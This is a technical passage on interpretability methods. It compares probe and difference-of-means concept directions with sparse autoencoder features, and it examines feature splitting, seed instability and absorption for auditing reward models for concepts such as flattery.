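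An SAE's encoder and decoder directions differ in the same way, since the encoder detects a feature and the decoder writes it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of vision networks, finds both kinds of direction for each concept and relates them to an SAE's encoder and decoder. It therefore makes sense to compare probes with encoder directions and differences of means with decoder directions.

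In real data, flattering answers may also be more enthusiastic. If the average difference in enthusiasm is 0.5, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes the two properties. The probe can still find (1, −1), as long as enthusiasm also varies within each group. But if every flattering example has s = 1 and every plain one has s = 0, the activations are (2, 1) and (0, 0), and neither method can distinguish flattery from enthusiasm.

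Probes rely on any cue that predicts the label, including cues that later layers don't use. With 4,096 entries per activation and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, so its accuracy is informative only on texts it wasn't trained on.

More examples help with some of these problems. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which computes concept directions from gradients, warns that a direction from a single example also captures the words and meanings specific to that text. Averaging over many pairs removes the differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that all the pairs share.

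The usual checks also don't show whether a direction tracks the named concept or something that varies with it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures the average cosine between the difference vectors of separate pairs, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) computes each direction twice, from random halves of the pairs. The two versions had a cosine of at least 0.91 for most concepts, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for some image directions. If all the flattering texts are longer than the plain ones, a direction that mostly tracks length will pass both checks.

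### Six ways to look for a match

Let u_i be the encoder direction of feature i, d_i its decoder direction and z_i its activation strength. Let y be 1 for texts that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

| Method | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder cosine | cos(u_i, v) | The threshold for firing |
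| Decoder cosine | cos(d_i, v) | When and how strongly the feature fires |
| Best single feature (k = 1 probe) | How well σ(a z_i + b) predicts y, for the best i | Concepts spread over several features |
| k-sparse probe | How well σ(a₁z₁ + … + a_k z_k + b) predicts y | Whether any one feature matches |
| F1 overlap | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How strongly the feature fires |
| Causal similarity | Agreement between changes in the model's output | Differences that don't affect the output |

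To choose the k features for a k-sparse probe, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first trained a probe on all the features with a penalty on large weights. They then kept the k features with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* uses a quicker method, keeping the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept.

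F1 combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of texts with the concept on which the feature fires, FP the number without the concept on which it fires, and FN the number with the concept on which it doesn't fire. The flattery feature in the previous section fired on 95 of 300 flattering answers and on 5 others. Its precision is 95%, but its F1 is only 190 / (190 + 5 + 205) = 0.475 because it missed 205 flattering answers.

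Causal similarity comes from Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. They ablate one feature, record how the model's output changes, do the same for another feature, and compare the two sets of changes across many texts. The method extends to a concept if y replaces the second feature's strength and v its decoder direction:

causal similarity = E[Δ_i · Δ_c] / √( E‖Δ_i‖² × E‖Δ_c‖² )

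Here Δ_i is the change from removing the feature, Δ_c is the change from removing the concept direction where the concept is present, and E is an average over texts.

Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the output is a linear function of the activation, with weight matrix J, this splits into two factors:

causal similarity = co-activation × cos(J d_i, J v)

co-activation = E[z_i y] / √( E[z_i²] × E[y²] )

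At a reward model's last layer, if we treat the normalisation as fixed, J is the reward head w_r, so J d_i and J v are single numbers and their cosine can only be +1 or −1. Suppose a bullet-point feature fires at a constant strength in every flattering answer and nowhere else, and both bullet points and flattery raise the reward. Their causal similarity is then 1, even if the two directions are at right angles. A chatbot has thousands of outputs, one for each possible next token, so removing bullet points and removing flattery would probably change them in different ways. Causal similarity is more informative at a reward model's earlier layers, where a feature's effect can vary from answer to answer.

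### When the methods disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the maximum decoder cosine and zero co-activation, or the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, one feature might fire on praise for the user's question and another on praise for the user's looks, while both add the same flattery vector. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their co-activation is 0 if the two kinds of praise never occur together. Conversely, two features that always fire together can add vectors at right angles, which gives a decoder cosine of 0.

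The simpler methods often agree. When Chanin and colleagues looked for features that track the first letter of a word, encoder cosine and the k = 1 probe gave nearly identical results. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of one SAE to those of another, once by encoder cosine and once by decoder cosine. Most features with similar decoder directions also had similar encoder directions, but for a smaller group the two methods gave different matches.

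Decoder cosine takes little compute because it needs only the weights, but this also limits what it can show. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high value shows that two features write in similar directions, not that they are active on the same tokens or that one affects the other. A low value can be misleading too. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature whose cosine with a probe for words starting with "s" was only 0.12. It still supplied the first-letter information for one word, because it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature for that letter.

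A good k-sparse probe doesn't imply that any single feature matches the concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proves that a set of features can predict every concept perfectly while each feature's match with any one concept is arbitrarily weak. For example, if each of 100 features is a slightly different blend of 100 independent concepts, a probe on all the features can recover every concept exactly, yet each feature correlates with any one concept at about 0.1.

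Something similar happens in trained models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a physics model's activations could pick out cases with large errors in the estimated direction of a particle. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the probe scored the large-error case higher 92.5% of the time. No single SAE feature passed the study's validation criteria for the same task, so the SAE had not isolated in one feature the information that the probe used.

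How well the best single feature matches a concept also depends on the SAE's design. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed the encoder to score activations by cosine similarity instead of dot product, which raised the average k = 1 probe score on eight datasets from 0.667 to 0.808. Scores for written descriptions of the features stayed at about 20%. So an SAE can get better at isolating concepts that researchers chose in advance without its features becoming easier to describe.

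Co-activation overstates the match between a concept and a feature that is almost always on. A feature that fires at the same strength in every text has a co-activation of 0.71 with any concept present in half of them, although it carries no information about the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) demonstrates the problem for neurons that a vision model had learned to match to bird attributes. Adding 1 to every activation cut the success of cosine matching from 99% to less than 1%. The paper recommends Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first. Frequent features are hard to avoid. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, typically supply about 8% of the total activation on an input.

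### Matching groups of features to human labels

The most thorough comparison with human labels concerns vision models, not reward models or other language models. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. They used two collections of photographs that people had labelled, one with 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and one with 80 kinds of object. For each label they found the single feature with the best F1, then tried small groups of features. The group method works like this:

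1. Start with all the images that have the label.
2. Pick the feature that best matches the images not yet covered.
3. Treat the label as predicted wherever any chosen feature fires.
4. Repeat until F1 stops improving or the group has three features.

Suppose three flattery features each fire on 95 of the 300 flattering answers and 5 that aren't flattering, with no overlap. Each has an F1 of 0.475, but together they fire on 285 of the 300 flattering answers and 15 others, for an F1 of 0.95.

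In step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a score that favours precision over recall, because features added later can pick up cases that earlier ones missed but can't remove their false positives. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features. Taking the features with the best individual scores worked badly, since they tended to duplicate each other. With ten features and one of the SAEs, this approach scored 0.08 above the chance baseline, compared with 0.34 for the step-by-step method.

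The chance baseline is the score of an SAE with random weights. It rises with the number of features because a larger set contains more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract it before comparing SAEs of different sizes. In the main CLIP experiments on birds, every type of SAE scored well below a linear probe trained directly on the image encoder's output.

A feature can match a concept's labels by coincidence, because of something else in the photographs. The feature that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE had four top images that were all related to tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's breast is solid or spotted, or whether a street scene includes an umbrella. After filtering, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 object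 pairs.

For each pair, the features matched to the added attribute should switch on, and those matched to the removed attribute should switch off. The score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the objects, where the edits only remove things. SAEs with random weights scored close to zero, as expected.

Label matching and tests on edited images often led to different conclusions about SAE size. On the bird images, TopK SAEs matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 features, but their scores on the edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. Across all the SAEs tested on object images, a better group match did not predict a better response to the edits, and SAEs with a better single-feature match tended to respond worse. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Their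 largest SAE had 4,096 features, far fewer than the SAEs in *SAFER* and SARM, so their caution about size may apply to reward models, but the specific sizes don't.

The edited images are an imperfect test. In a blind recheck of 150 bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter, the researchers rejected about 11%. Features matched to unedited attributes also changed state in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for an auditor who wants a feature to respond to only one thing.

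The same test could work for a reward model by replacing a neutral sentence in an answer with a flattering one of the same length. The results might be messier than for images. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that the size of these changes didn't match the change in the set of active features.

### How large does a cosine have to be?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. An activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations, which would be about 0.031 for this model.

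That rule is reasonable for two directions chosen in advance but far too lenient for picking the best of many features. Among 65,536 random directions, about 1,500 would exceed 0.031 by chance, and the highest value would be about 0.07.

Real activations need an even stricter baseline because they are not random directions. In the same study, activations from two unrelated texts had an average cosine of 0.75 in the middle layers of one model. Most of each activation was a component that nearly all texts shared. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found average cosines between images ranging from 0.07 to 0.52 in three image encoders, and showed that the more concentrated encoders get higher interpretability scores even though their features are no more coherent.

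Subtracting the average activation removes the shared component, and a difference of means does this automatically. But the differences may still vary mainly along a few directions. Unrelated directions typically have cosines of about ±0.016 when the variation is spread over 4,096 dimensions, but about ±0.1 when nearly all of it is spread over 100.

A researcher can estimate the right baseline by randomly swapping which text in each pair counts as the positive one, recomputing the direction, and repeating this many times. This accounts for concentrated activations but not for flaws in the texts, such as positive examples that are always longer. Detecting those flaws requires directions for unrelated concepts, built from texts written in the same way. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), another vision study, takes a lower reference point from random directions and an upper one from how well SAEs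 capture real activations.

No single cosine cutoff will suit every SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the decoder directions of features matched to words with similar beginnings. The median cosine between them was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072.

### The six concept directions in two reward models

Nadaf's experiment shows why the baseline matters. It compares six concept directions with the reward head in the Skywork model and ArmoRM, using contrasting texts for each concept. For a causal test, Nadaf adds αv to the activation at the last token, where v is the concept direction and α ranges from −2 to 2, and measures how much the reward changes per unit of α. This change is the slope in the table, and the fourth column gives the slope divided by the cosine.

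| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Skywork ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

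Every cosine in the table has an absolute value above 0.031, so all twelve would count as above chance by the two-standard-deviation rule. The Skywork values are more than 15 standard deviations from zero.

The slopes appear to confirm the cosines, but in Skywork the ratio between them is about 2.9 for all six concepts. The reason is probably the layer. The appendix says that the library adds the vector at the layer from which it took the direction, which is the final layer by default. Nadaf doesn't state separately which layer the table uses. If it is the final one, only the normalisation and the reward head come afterwards, and with the normalisation treated as fixed,

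w_r · (h + αv) − w_r · h = α ‖w_r‖ cos(v, w_r)

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant. The small variation in the ratio between the two could come from the normalisation, which also rescales each entry of the activation separately. In ArmoRM the ratio varies by a factor of about two, which makes sense because ArmoRM has no single reward direction and the cosine uses an average.

Nadaf considers the straight-line response in Skywork strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But under this explanation, any vector, even a random one, would produce a nearly straight line. Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be a real causal test, since the later layers could then amplify, block or reverse its effect.

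The cosines have a similar problem. If the directions come from the final layer, the dot product w_r · m is, again apart from normalisation, the average reward of the example texts with the concept minus the average reward of those without it. A positive cosine therefore means that the texts with the concept scored higher on average.

This makes the results for confidence and hedging suspicious. The two are near opposites, so a model that rewards one should penalise the other, yet both have positive cosines with the reward direction, 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. Half the sum of the two directions, which is the part they share, has a dot product of 0.253 with the unit-length reward direction, while half their difference, which is the part that separates them, has a dot product of 0.008. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine for "confident rather than hedging"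 is 0.011, which is within the range expected by chance.

Something other than confidence must therefore explain most of the alignment. The texts written to display a concept may have been longer, more careful or more complete than their counterparts. The high cosine for verbosity and the narrow range of all six cosines (0.245 to 0.340) both fit this explanation.

Nadaf also compared pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as length or tone, and the results support this suspicion. Skywork gave lower rewards to answers that were longer, more confident or agreed with a user's false claim, yet the matching concept direction has a positive cosine in all three cases. For agreement, Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the reversals for length and confidence. A component shared by all six directions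 would explain all three reversals. The evidence is weak because the experiment used only two or three pairs per property.

Nadaf proposes editing the reward head by subtracting a concept's direction, such as agreement's, from w_r. If the agreement direction overlaps heavily with the other concepts' directions, the edit would also reduce the reward for helpful, formal, confident and hedging answers. The shared component could also mislead a search for SAE features, because a feature for long, complete answers might best match several of the six concepts. A researcher could check for this by subtracting the average of the six directions from each one and repeating the search. A better solution is to compute the confidence direction from confident and hedging versions of the same answer, matched for length.

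## Why does one concept spread over several features?

An auditor with a good direction for flattery may still find no single SAE feature that matches it. In the previous section's example, three flattery features each activated on about a third of the flattering answers, and together on nearly all of them. Groups like this are common, and they can make a concept look less important to the reward than it is. They have several causes, and adding up the features in a group makes sense for only some of those causes.

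### How a larger dictionary splits a feature

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon feature splitting. They trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The smallest SAE, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

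Two of the three features were easy to name, since one fired mostly on letters in base64 and the other on digits. The third made sense only after the researchers decoded the strings that triggered it and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover everything that had activated the original feature.

A larger dictionary can reduce reconstruction error by splitting a broad feature, which has only one decoder direction, into narrower ones. Suppose praise for a user's writing adds (1, 0.3) to an activation and praise for the user's looks adds (1, −0.3). A single flattery feature with the direction (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 in both cases. Two features, one for each kind of praise, remove the error. This adds one entry to the dictionary but leaves L0 the same, because only one of the two features fires at a time.

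Splitting a concept often lowers the error more than using the extra feature for a new concept. If 3% of texts contain flattery and the split lowers the squared error on each of them by 0.09, the average error falls by 0.03 × 0.09 = 0.0027. A feature for a new concept that adds a vector of length 1 but occurs in one text in a thousand would lower the average by at most 0.001. Training can therefore produce a second flattery feature rather than a first feature for something rare, such as a veiled threat.

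Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarise them. On this view, when a feature splits in a larger dictionary, the new features are closer to the true ones. But the features in their results did not form a strict tree, because they could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

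### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues looked for splits using the k-sparse probes described earlier. They trained probes to recognise a word's first letter from SAE features, adding one feature at a time. If the extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as another piece of the same concept.

An SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, splits the concept "starts with L" by case. Feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". F1 rose sharply when the probe could use both features. For the letter N, adding a second feature made little difference.

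Suppose 850 of 1,000 tokens that start with L are lowercase, and one feature detects the lowercase tokens perfectly while another detects the capitalized ones perfectly. The lowercase feature alone has an F1 of 1,700 / (1,700 + 150) = 0.92. Adding the capital feature raises it to 1, a jump of 0.08, which is within the 0.05 to 0.1 range the researchers saw for real splits.

The test can miss features that cover only a few of a concept's cases. If the second feature covers a share s of the cases and the first covers the rest, adding the second raises F1 by s / (2 − s), so the test doesn't count it if it covers less than about 6% of the cases. The error is larger when a concept is split into many pieces. If 50 perfectly precise features each covered 2% of a concept, the test would count only eight of them, with a combined F1 of 0.28.

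F1 can also jump because an added feature removes false positives. Suppose a praise feature fires on both flattering answers and film reviews. A probe that gives a film feature a negative weight will raise F1 by excluding the reviews, but the film feature isn't part of the concept of flattery. An auditor should therefore check that the added feature has a positive weight and fires on cases that the first one missed.

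Chanin and colleagues found more splits in sparser SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that too tight a limit on active features may be the main cause. It tracked features for the prefix "a" in SAEs of increasing size. With 512 features, a single feature fired on 88 to 100% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best feature still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24 to 39% of the examples for each of the other three. With 131,072 features, a single feature again fired on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest one, the drop at 2,048 features disappeared.

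### Features that stand for combinations

A concept can also be spread out because each feature combines it with something else. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could describe three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for every combination, and a blue square would activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no feature for blue alone.

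This kind of composition affects the reward differently from an ordinary split. Suppose flattery adds 0.9 to the reward and a medical topic subtracts 0.5. A feature for flattering medical answers contributes 0.4, and a feature for plain medical answers contributes −0.5. The flattering answer scores 0.9 higher than the plain one, but neither feature contributes that amount. The auditor has to take the difference between the two contributions, because adding up every feature with "flattering" in its label would give the wrong number.

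To find out how common composition is, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features and was trained on activations from GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

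GPT-4o-mini then used descriptions of the parts to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, though, so one apt part such as "sports leagues" would often be enough to identify rugby. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. The parts are informative, but much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the variation left unexplained.

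In another experiment, called stitching, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicated it. Features whose decoder cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction.

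By that measure, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's average squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on texts where the "make sure" feature was active. An auditor who finds no match for a concept can't assume the concept is spread over several features, because the SAE may have missed it.

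Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further. Stitching showed that small SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE showed that features in large ones can often be broken down into simpler ones. They conclude that no single dictionary size provides canonical units, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

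*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the idea that such units exist. It proves that, if a model's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, SAEs with suitable sparsity recover the most common directions first and add rarer ones as they grow. In its experiments, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, including those with 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

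The two results are compatible, because many features in a small SAE can survive in a larger one even if many of the larger one's additional features are combinations. The persistence results come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. A reward model's last activation also has to summarise a whole answer, so the results may carry over better to reward models than to ordinary chatbots, but nobody appears to have tested this.

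### Concepts that form a curve

Some concepts vary continuously, so they have no natural pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied years, ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these forms a curve or surface, called a manifold, in the model's activations. The days of the week, for example, lie around a loop. Moving an activation from Wednesday's position towards Thursday's changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

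A flat loop needs only a few directions, so an SAE could represent a loop of days with the same few features, firing at different strengths for each day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. At the other extreme, the SAE could split the loop into separate features for separate days. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found something in between, which they call dilution. Many features each covered part of a shape, with a lot of overlap, and rebuilding the shape took far more features than its dimensions required. Among the features for calendar years, some fired on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade.

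For a reward model, the curve can matter more than the number of features. Suppose guarded answers have the activation (−1, 0), moderately confident ones (0, 1) and completely certain ones (1, 0), and the reward is the dot product of the activation with w_r = (0, 1). The rewards are then 0, 1 and 0, so the model prefers moderate confidence. Subtracting the guarded activation from the certain one gives a concept direction of (2, 0), whose dot product with w_r is 0. An auditor who relied on this direction would wrongly conclude that confidence doesn't affect the reward.

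In an invented example, a reward model scores medium confidence above both low and high confidence. Three features, one for each level, would make this preference immediately visible. A linear reward head could not produce it if the activations for the three levels lay in order on a straight line. Bhalla and colleagues found that the activations for the degree of uncertainty in scientific text do form a curve.

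### Different random seeds, different features

If an SAE can split a concept in several equally good ways, the split it learns may depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

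SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a cosine of only 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A good label score therefore doesn't show that a second training run would find the same feature.

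In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. That is much higher than 42%, but their SAEs were smaller and they compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

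The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones. Their labels mostly described surface details such as fragments of words. An auditor may still need to check them, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect on next-word prediction. A fragment that hardly affects the next word could still affect the score from a reward model that penalises URLs.

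Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, while the features they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Similarly, one SAE might divide flattery by what the answer praises and another by how strongly it praises.

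The "a" example suggests that letting more SAE features fire at once reduces splitting, but both studies of random seeds found that it also makes features less reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features rose from 5% with 32 active features to 12% with 80. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but left more of the activation unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues had some success pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and briefly retraining, which gave stable SAEs with nearly the usual accuracy.

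Agreement between runs doesn't rule out splitting, because every run may split flattery the same way if that split lowers the loss.

### Small changes of wording

The features that represent a concept can also change from one text to the next within a single SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five compatible adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60% of the noun's original features, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The losses grew with the number of adjectives.

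A TopK SAE inevitably loses some features, since every new feature has to displace another, but other types of SAE lost features too. Absorption, where a specific feature takes over from a general one, could also cause the loss, but SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers. Most of those had faded to near their threshold, with no sign of strong suppression.

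Some of these losses may be correct, since a feature that responds to a noun directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The study looked at individual nouns in ordinary language models, so the percentages may not apply to the last token of a long answer. Still, an auditor who finds the features for "a thoughtful question" can't assume the same ones will fire on "a really thoughtful question".

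### How a split distorts the reward ranking

Suppose a reward model scores flattering answers 0.9 higher, and the SAE has split flattery into three features, depending on what the answer praises. Each feature fires in a different third of the flattering answers and adds 0.9 when it does. An unrelated feature for numbered lists adds 0.5 to every flattering answer.

| Feature | Praise for the question | Praise for the writing | Praise for the user's looks | Average |
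|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Flattery 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Flattery 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Numbered list | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All flattery features | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ranking single features by average contribution puts the list feature first and the three flattery features next, although those three together contribute nearly twice as much as the list feature. An auditor who follows up only the top feature will miss flattery. Ranking features by their contribution when active would solve the problem in this case, but not if all three flattery features fired in every flattering answer and each added 0.3.

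The ranking can also depend on the random seed. An SAE trained with a different seed might divide the same flattery into features that contribute 0.7 and 0.2 on average. Flattery would then come first, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

At the last layer, adding the three features' contributions gives the correct total of 0.9. At earlier layers, where effects don't simply add up, the auditor can switch off the whole group at once and measure the drop in reward. This also deals with redundancy, which can hide a feature's effect when only that feature is removed. The URL, repeated-text and "thank you" families that Riggs found are good candidates for measuring as groups.

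However, the auditor now has to decide which features belong together. Decoder cosine can miss related features, because two features can serve the same concept without pointing in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder cosine failed to separate the three groups, while two measures based on when features fire worked best. The first is how often one feature is active when the other is. The second, an Ising model, estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that another fires, after accounting for all the other features.

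The Ising model can group features that never fire together, like the three in the table, because it counts two features as connected when one firing makes the other much less likely to fire. This could be a problem in reward models, where features for refusing a request and for complying with it also tend not to fire together. A group containing both could have a total near zero even if refusals strongly affect the reward. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as a workaround, since many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

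A loosely defined group can also outrank flattery just by being large, since thirty features that contribute 0.05 each add up to 1.5. Comparing each group with random groups of the same size and similar activity would help. The auditor should also group the competing features, because grouping only the features of the suspected concept makes that concept look more important relative to everything else. For example, if the list feature belongs to a formatting group that also includes headings and bold type, that group might contribute more than flattery after all.

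### When a split is useful

Splitting isn't always a defect. Chanin and colleagues point out that the two "L" features are still easy to identify, and that some tasks call for separate uppercase and lowercase features. If the larger SAE hadn't split the original base64 feature, Bricken and colleagues wouldn't have learned that their model distinguishes different kinds of base64. One of these kinds is base64 that decodes to ordinary text, and people probably wouldn't have thought to collect labelled examples of it.

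An auditor of a reward model may need the finer distinction. Suppose the model adds 0.6 for praising good work and subtracts 0.6 for praising poor work. If both kinds of praise are equally common, a single praise feature has an average effect of zero, and so does a group that combines the two. Separate features would show that the model rewards honest feedback, or that it rewards flattery if it instead adds 0.6 in both cases.

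## Why does a feature stay silent when its concept is present?

When a concept splits cleanly, an auditor can easily recognise the pieces, such as separate features for lowercase and capital L. It is harder when a feature appears to cover a whole concept but fails to fire on scattered examples of it. Chanin and colleagues traced many of these gaps to what they named feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of the general one and its decoder direction supplies both concepts. In a reward model, a feature labelled as something else can therefore carry the reward for flattery.

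### The "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues chose a task with undisputed answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on these activations, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

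In layer 3 , feature 6510 of an SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so a labelling model would probably name it after the word and not mention spelling.

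Ablation showed that the model relies on feature 1085 to spell "short". The researchers measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other letters. Removing feature 1085 cut this margin by more than 6, while no other feature's effect reached 0.5.

That result could also be explained by the model needing to know which word it is spelling. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the part of feature 1085's decoder direction that points along the S probe, then repeated the ablation with what was left. The effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore using the feature's small "starts with S" component, which has a large effect because the feature fires so strongly on "short". Since the probe was trained on S words in general, its direction is unlikely to represent "short" in particular.

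### How common are the gaps?

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Find the main features for the letter with k-sparse probes. If the concept has split cleanly, all the pieces count as main features.
2. Collect the words on which every main feature is silent but the linear probe is right.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each active feature helps the model name the letter.
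4. Count a word as absorbed if the most helpful feature has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1 larger than that of the runner-up.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main features miss 200 of them, and 120 of those pass step 4. The absorption rate is 12%, and the other 80 misses remain unexplained.

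The rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out words where several features share the absorbed direction and words where the main feature fires only weakly. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so ablating features at the word has little effect.

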